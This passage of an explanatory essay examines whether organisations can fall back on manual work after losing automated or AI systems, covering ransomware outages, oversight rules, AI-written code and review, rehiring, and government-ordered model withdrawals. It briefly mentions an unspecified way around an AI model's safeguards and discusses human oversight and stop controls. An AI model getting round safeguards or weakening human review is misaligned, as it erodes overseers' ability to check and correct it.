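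The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro coped better with a ransomware attack in March 2019. All of its roughly 35,000 employees worked with pen and paper for the first few days, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). Retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return to their plants, which illustrates Bainbridge's point that automated plants depend on skills from an earlier generation. But Briggs, writing for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, doesn't say how many people returned or how much they contributed.

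Some of what helped Hydro during the cyber-attack was available only by luck. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* reports that a sales manager in Belgium had printed his plant's entire order book a few hours before anyone discovered the attack. In Hamburg, staff used an emergency plan that included a list of 16,000 spare parts, which they had printed months before. Both printouts kept a plant working, but the company could expect to have only Hamburg's in another attack.

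Hydro also had spare labour because the attack had stopped other work. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes a plant where salespeople, who couldn't use their computers, put on safety gear and carried paper orders to workers on the floor. If the systems were withdrawn permanently, the company would need them back in sales. Other employees replaced the lost system instead of working without one. In Denmark, IT staff bought a server and 25 PCs, wrote new software for the shop floor and installed it at four plants.

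The worst-hit division, Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium components, was producing at about 50 percent in the first few days, according to HARBOR Aluminum's *Hydro's extrusion production expected to recover to a 60% rate today* (2019). Nine days after the attack, three of the division's four units were at 80 to 85 percent, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*. The fourth, Building Systems, was at 40 to 50 percent, up from 20 percent a day earlier. Hydro's other divisions could produce close to normal, though with a lot of manual work.

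These figures are far better than the air traffic controllers' mainly because much of the machinery still worked. The attack had cut plants off from the systems that showed what to make and for whom, but people could often pass on that information on paper while machines shaped the aluminium.

Hydro (2019) estimated that the attack cost it NOK 300 million to 350 million in the first full week, roughly two fifths of its later estimate of about NOK 800 million in total. Costs fell as the company restored its computers. After a withdrawal, nobody would restore them, so the extra cost of working on paper would continue.

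A more recent outage, at the Japanese brewer Asahi, lasted long enough to resemble a withdrawal. Ransomware disabled the company's ordering and shipping systems in Japan on 29 September 2025. Its breweries were undamaged and restarted within days, but staff had to take orders by phone and fax and process them by hand. Electronic ordering didn't resume until December, and the company expected distribution to return to normal in February 2026. Asahi reported that its October sales of beer and other alcohol were about 90 percent of the previous year's, but its soft drink sales were only about 60 percent.

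Asahi had given priority to its main products, which probably explains some of that difference. If somebody chooses what to do first, a fallback can protect more of an organisation's important work than its throughput suggests. A brewer can ship its best-selling beer and leave some soft drinks in the warehouse, but a benefits office has much less freedom to choose between applicants. Asahi also put off publishing its financial results, which a company can't do every quarter.

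### Fallback by rule

US nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring a fallback that people can use. A single software fault can disable every copy of a digital safety system at once, a weakness that also affected NATS. Since 1993, Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy has required the main control room to have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, and these must be independent of the safety computer and different from it. In 2023 the commission gave companies more scope to use risk analysis in deciding what protection a plant needs.

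In addition to that equipment policy, separate regulations set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift and require operators to pass a practical test every year and a written exam every two years. Under the commission's guidance, a company that relies on operators to respond to a software failure should show that they can do so in the time available. The fallback is therefore staffed and practiced, but the operators' job in such an emergency is to make the reactor safe, not to generate electricity by hand for months.

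Nuclear operators typically spend about one week in six in training. An organisation whose staff train that much needs 20 percent more people to do the same work. The extra staffing is the cost of maintaining the skills of people who already have other duties, whereas most of the cost of NATS's 200 people would have come from employing them at all.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm that relies on an outside IT service for a critical function to have an exit plan, so that it can leave the supplier without disrupting its business. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it from time to time. It must also identify alternatives and prepare to move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house.

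This law requires more than a document, but it doesn't require the firm to have anyone who can do the work by hand. The firm could comply by switching from one AI supplier to another, as it could under Shelby's AI Resilience Framework.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. They must be designed so that the people overseeing them can ignore or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely with a button or something similar. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet.

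The act therefore requires staff who can supervise the AI and stop it, but it doesn't require enough staff to do the AI's work afterwards. A benefits office could comply fully and still be unable to process applications the day after it switched the system off. Keeping enough staff to take over would cost much more than supervision. When the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using high-risk AI about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which might pay for a couple of months of one employee's time.

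The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* came closer to describing a real fallback. Under one of its five principles, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a person if it failed. Organisations should train the staff who provided this help and maintain the process for as long as the system was in use. Help should be available immediately when the matter was urgent, such as when a system could withhold someone's wages. But the blueprint was not binding, and it didn't specify how many people an organisation should be able to help at once.

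In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which issues instructions to federal agencies, made part of this compulsory. Where AI affected people's rights, agencies had to let them opt out in favour of a human alternative if practicable. The office replaced those instructions in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which has no such opt-out. Agencies using "high-impact" AI must still train operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They must also include a fail-safe where practicable, and safely stop using a system that doesn't meet the requirements.

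The memorandum doesn't require agencies to keep enough staff to take over from a system they have to stop. An agency could therefore have a clear duty to stop using its AI but, like Arkansas in 2018, have no approved way to assess incoming applications.

### Why a person in the loop is not a fallback

Much of this regulation relies on a person checking what an algorithm does. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for this, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require human discretion or "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from existing research that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about faulty algorithms and letting agencies and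 suppliers shift the blame to junior staff.

Human oversight, as Green defines it, is not evidence that an agency has a manual process. He uses the term for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. This oversight can only happen while the algorithm is running, so an agency can meet an oversight requirement every day for years even if no one ever completes a case without the algorithm.

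Overseeing an algorithm also takes far fewer people than doing its work by hand. In the earlier example of an invented office that receives 1,000 cases a day, one person can process 10 by hand, or one every 45 minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If a reviewer spends three minutes checking each of the algorithm's decisions, seven people can check all 1,000. Without the algorithm, those seven could process 70 cases a day, or 7 percent of the total.

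NATS had almost exactly this arrangement. Its staff corrected the plans that the software rejected, so they were already in post, with equipment and recent practice. When the software stopped, they could handle only about 7.5 percent of the busy-hour load, because NATS had just enough staff and terminals for corrections.

The best reply to Green is that his evidence concerns how well people catch an algorithm's mistakes, not how well they work without it. A caseworker who approves the algorithm's recommendations too readily may still be able to assess a case from scratch. Laws that require competent reviewers with authority to overrule an algorithm also keep in place some people, records and legal powers that an agency could use to rebuild manual capacity. Michigan's unemployment agency still had staff who could take over fraud decisions after MiDAS had been making them for almost two years.

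Neither Green's findings nor a rule requiring reviewers shows whether reviewers can still do the work, so somebody would have to test them. Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. The agency could include evidence of how many cases its staff can handle without the algorithm.

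Giving reviewers some cases without showing them the algorithm's answer could provide that evidence fairly cheaply. In the invented office, 20 such cases a day would require two extra employees and cost about $100,000 a year. Each of the nine reviewers would complete about two cases a day from start to finish, and the office would learn how quickly and accurately they worked. The reviewers could also teach newcomers if the office had to switch the algorithm off. But on the first day without it, the nine reviewers could process only 90 of the 1,000 cases.

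## Whether delegation to AI wears down the fallback further

AI may weaken an organisation's manual fallback more than earlier automation did. It could let the organisation take on more work than its staff can do by hand, reduce the number of newcomers who learn to do that work, and take over many kinds of work at once. Much of the evidence so far comes from software development, where people adopted AI early and their tools record who changed what.

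### More work than people could take back

Google reported in 2026 that AI writes 75 percent of its new code. Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. Both figures come from companies that sell AI.

Even if these shares are accurate, they don't show how much work people could take back, because that also depends on how much total output has grown. If Anthropic's developers still write as much code by hand as they used to, an 80 percent share for AI means total output has grown fivefold, and people alone could produce a fifth of it. If AI has instead replaced four fifths of what they used to write, output hasn't grown, and the same people could in principle write all of it.

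*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured that rise at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review before merging it. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. If the AI disappeared and everyone went back to their old pace, they could handle about 48 percent of the new volume, even with their skills intact.

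That figure credits AI with the whole increase. To isolate AI's own effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a benchmark. The share that people could carry without AI is the inverse of each estimate:

| Measure of the increase | Size of the increase | Share staff could carry without AI |
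|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, including engineers with none that month | 2.31 times | 43% |
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times | 48% |
| AI's own effect, simpler model | 1.72 times | 58% |
| AI's own effect, main estimate | 1.46 times | 68% |

The real share could be lower than any of these, because the calculation assumes that developers have forgotten nothing and could work on AI-written code as fast as on their own. But few companies are likely to see gains this large. The company studied put no limit on spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound. In code from before 2022, adopting AI raised output by an average of 12 percent, a gain that could be due to chance. Staff who maintain old software, as many government programmers do, might therefore lose little output without AI.

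This company was in business in early 2025 at half its current speed. Earlier automation often left a much wider gap between what the system did and what people could do without it. The software at NATS did about 12 times as much as its staff could do by hand, and Robodebt's gap was wider still. A software company can also postpone new features, while air traffic controllers have to handle aircraft already in the air. So far, the volume of AI-written code is weak evidence that AI is worse for fallback than older systems were.

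The change in who reads the code is more worrying. Developers use reviews to catch faults, but also to learn about code that somebody else wrote. At this company, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Total volume more than tripled, because the company also had more developers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, and the number that went through without a human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to roughly 99.

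The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent, but there were so many more pull requests that the number with human comments still rose by about two thirds. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. So the company had no obvious reason to slow down, even though a growing part of its software was code that perhaps nobody had read closely.

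*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, including on changes with no sign of AI use, which the paper presents as a hint that they were paying less attention. It could also mean that automated reviewers were dealing with the simple faults first. By the end of the period, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI use, but the true share is probably higher because AI use doesn't always leave a trace.

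Managers may find it hard to notice a loss of skill, because output used to be their evidence of skill. Yao makes this point about student essays, and it applies just as well to code. A developer who submitted 20 sound pull requests a month in 2024 could presumably write software, but the same record in 2026 is much weaker evidence of what that person could do without AI.

### Maintaining code that nobody wrote by hand

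An organisation that stopped using AI for programming would have to write new software by hand and also maintain the AI-written software for as long as people used it. An automated system that processes flight plans leaves little behind when it stops.

Bun, a widely used program for running code written in JavaScript, is an extreme example. Its creator, Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. He estimates that by hand it would have taken three engineers a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so he has an interest in the result, but he gives a detailed account of the process:

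1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. One copy of Claude translated each file. Two others, which saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, looked for faults, and another round of work fixed what they found. At the peak about 64 copies were running at once.
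4. Claude then kept correcting the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks.

Sumner mostly watched the output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions instead of correcting the code himself. The work added about a million lines of code, far more than one person could read carefully in 11 days.

Sumner argues that his team can still maintain the Rust version of Bun, because Claude translated the old code so literally that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. He read much of the translation alongside the original. His argument is plausible, but it means the team's understanding comes from code that people wrote earlier. Sumner wrote the first version himself, over a year, before he had AI help. In that respect, Bun's team resembles Bainbridge's former manual operators.

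Their advantage may not last, because the team plans to gradually move the code away from the Zig original. In some parts of Bun, when an automated test finds a fault, Claude already proposes the repair and people review it. Knowledge of Zig can also mislead programmers. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust left a line out of the finished program because it was inside a check meant only for testing, which broke a feature that depended on that line. A programmer reading the line as Zig could easily have missed this.

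The tests would help anybody who had to take over by hand, because they record what Bun is supposed to do without depending on its programming language or anyone's memory. An organisation with tests this thorough has part of its written procedure in a form it can check every day, which the Finnish accountants did not have.

Bun also gives some support to the view that lost capacity can be replaced. Sumner writes that until recently a project like Bun was stuck with the language it started in. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. If AI makes rewriting quick, organisations will find it easier to get rid of bad software. But they will need AI to do it, so AI itself could become harder to withdraw.

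For now, Bun's team could go back to the last Zig version, since it still exists and people know how to maintain it. Doing so would reintroduce old bugs, including 128 that the Rust version fixes, and it will get harder with each feature the team adds only to the Rust version.

### Whether fewer people are learning the work

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in an August 2026 update to the "Canaries" research that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A month later, Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates.

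Both findings can be right. Suppose a fifth of young graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, and employment in those jobs falls by 19 percent. Just under 4 percent of the graduates then have to find something else to do. If nine in ten succeed, unemployment among graduates rises by only about 0.4 percentage points, which is hard to see in the statistics. Fallback capacity, though, depends on whether they learned the exposed job. A would-be programmer who becomes a nurse isn't unemployed, but she won't be available to take over from an AI programmer in 2036. The Canaries figure is therefore more relevant to fallback capacity, provided AI caused the gap and the gap lasts.

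AI may not have caused all of the hiring slump. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, interest rates rose at about the time chatbots became popular, and some firms moved junior work abroad. Any of these would shrink the supply of trained people too. The cause matters mainly for whether hiring recovers, because a slump due to interest rates could end when rates fall, while one due to AI probably wouldn't.

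How newcomers learn may matter more than how many there are. In a profession where people work for 40 years, newcomers replace about 2.5 percent of the workforce each year. If 19 percent fewer join, the profession shrinks by about half a percent a year, or 5 percent in a decade. If the usual number join but none learns to work without AI, the share of people who can work unaided falls by 2.5 percentage points a year, or 25 points in a decade. The experiments in which students and programmers learned less when an AI did the exercise for them are a reason to take this worst case seriously.

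Some large employers have decided to hire more beginners. IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Its HR head, Nickle LaMoreaux, asked what would happen in three to five years if the company stopped investing in new staff (IBTimes UK, *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*). Amazon's cloud business said it would recruit about 11,000 interns and recent graduates this year, and that it employs more software developers than two years ago (IBTimes UK).

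These plans weaken the prediction that firms will stop training people, but they don't guarantee a fallback. *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* (Thubron) reports that IBM's new jobs will focus on judgement, customers and overseeing AI. IBM's human resources assistant already resolves 94 percent of routine queries and leaves the other 6 percent to people. New staff in many offices learn on routine cases, and if they see only the exceptions, they may never learn how ordinary cases work. If the assistant disappeared, people would also face about 17 times as many routine queries as they handle now.

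### Several tasks losing their fallback together

When an organisation loses one system, it often borrows people from other departments, as Norsk Hydro did after its cyber-attack. This works only while most other work continues normally. If a company loses an AI supplier that it uses for many tasks, as in Shelby's example, several departments need help on the same day and none can lend staff.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that institutions sharing the same few models may fail together. Such institutions could also lose their skills together. If every insurer in a country delegated claims to AI at about the same time, each would lose its experienced assessors over the same few years, and none could hire replacements from another.

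Few industries are close to that point. About 22 percent of US firms used AI by July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's business survey. The share of work delegated to AI is presumably much smaller, because a firm that uses AI for one minor task counts the same as one that uses it for everything. The other 78 percent of firms still employ people who do the work without AI, so for now the rebuilding view is right that such people can be hired from elsewhere.

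National averages can hide industries where adoption is nearly complete. He and colleagues cite a 2025 Google survey in which 90 percent of respondents in software development had adopted AI, and a 2026 survey in which over 70 percent of developers used it daily. If a shared loss of fallback occurs, it will probably appear first in software, long before most US firms use AI at all. Nearly every other industry depends on software, so a firm that has never used AI could still have trouble if its suppliers' programmers couldn't work without it.

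### What companies did after cutting staff

Several companies have cut staff because of AI and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had said its chatbot did the work of about 700 customer service employees. In 2025 it began hiring people for that work again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. But according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, the chatbot still handles routine enquiries, and people take the complicated ones. Klarna therefore restored part of its human service without having to hire about 700 people.

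The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It reversed the cuts on 21 August and admitted that it hadn't considered everything relevant. The bank should have been more cautious, because 2,000 calls a week spread over 45 jobs is about nine per person per working day. That would justify all the cuts only if each call took most of an hour or the staff had few other duties.

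The union said calls had been rising and that the bank was drafting staff to work overtime. If so, the remaining employees did the work in the meantime, as people do in an outage. The bank reversed the cuts within two months, so the people who had held those jobs could hardly have forgotten how to do them. The reversal also restored jobs, which doesn't mean the bank switched off the bot.

Ford appears in many accounts of AI reversals, but it fits less well. The company said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI tools for quality control had disappointed. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers, but Ford didn't say that it had dismissed them because of AI. The tools lacked the engineers' experience, partly because nobody had written it down. Ford could still find such people, and some of them are now teaching younger staff.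 That would be much harder once a whole generation had retired.

Surveys suggest that rehiring is common, but they differ on how common. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers, and news reports give a figure of around 30 percent but differ on what it measures. Some describe it as the share of all managers surveyed whose organisation had cut a job because of AI and later refilled it. Others count only managers whose organisation had made such cuts, and describe it as the share of those who later refilled a job. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, found that 32 percent of organisations that had dismissed people because of AI later had to rehire. Both firms may benefit if employers believe that cutting staff was a mistake.

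Customer service, at least, also has fewer AI-related staff cuts to reverse than headlines suggest. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner, reported in TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*, only 20 percent had reduced their staff because of AI. The same article mentions a forecast by another research firm, Forrester, that companies would use the return to human workers as a chance to move work to cheaper countries, in which case the former staff would not get it back.

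Rehiring is possible but may be expensive. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI* describes a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 US workers for the recruitment company SHL. Fewer than 7 percent said they would refuse to return to a former employer under any circumstances. Nearly half would want a significant pay rise, and 43 percent would want a written guarantee of job security. People who need a job may accept less than they tell a survey, but the answers suggest that a firm can't count on getting its old staff back for their old pay.

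Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, avoided that problem by keeping people. Its chatbot handles about 47 percent of customer enquiries, and the company has retrained many of the staff who did that work to be interior design advisers. For the first year or two, they could probably go back to answering enquiries because they would still remember the job. But they now bring in money as designers, so moving them back would reduce sales. Ingka didn't keep them as a fallback, and unless they practise, they will gradually lose the skills to act as one.

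In all these cases, people took back part of the work or never gave it up, and AI mostly stayed in use alongside them. The reversals show that firms can correct an overestimate of AI within a few years, but they provide little evidence about whether a firm could do without AI after relying on it for a decade.

### Withdrawing one model and withdrawing AI

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after learning of a way around the model's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

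Customers didn't have to go back to working by hand. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that all its models other than Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5 would stay available. Customers could return to whatever they had used the week before, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, or switch to a competitor. Since Fable 5 came back, Opus 4.8 has automatically answered requests to Fable 5 that a safety filter blocks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

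A sudden withdrawal could hardly be easier than this one, because nobody can come to depend on a model in three days. In *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, the law firm Steptoe drew the lesson that firms shouldn't rely on a single model for critical work.

An older AI model is far easier to return to than Canada's old payroll system. AI companies often run several generations of a model at once, and a customer can sometimes switch between them by editing a setting. The company that He and colleagues studied stopped using Cursor, an AI coding tool, in February 2026, and the company's output kept rising because most developers had already switched to another tool. But the supplier decides how long to keep an old model running, so the customer can't preserve this fallback on its own.

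Replacing a model is harder once an organisation has built procedures around it. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over the company's refusal to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The military had six months to phase Claude out. A month earlier, an official had conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because competitors were behind in specialised government uses.

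Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were deliberately slow to stop using Claude, and that others prepared to go back to it in the hope that the dispute would end. One contractor complained that Grok, another company's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Getting systems approved again without Claude could take months, and retraining the people who relied on it would probably take much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

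The Pentagon had full authority to drop Claude and still met resistance, which fits the argument that an organization can keep the authority to switch off a system after losing the practical ability to do so. But users mainly complained that the replacement was worse, not that they had forgotten how to work without AI. They probably hadn't, since the military had been using Claude for only a short time. The plan was to move to other models, so even a complete phase-out wouldn't test whether staff could do the work themselves.

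None of these substitutes would help if the law required a human decision, or if all the available models shared the fault. The Fable 5 case came closer to the second possibility than the easy recovery suggests. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software weaknesses that had led to the order. It argued that this showed the government had overreacted. But if that ability did justify withdrawing Fable 5, it would also have justified withdrawing the models that customers were falling back on.
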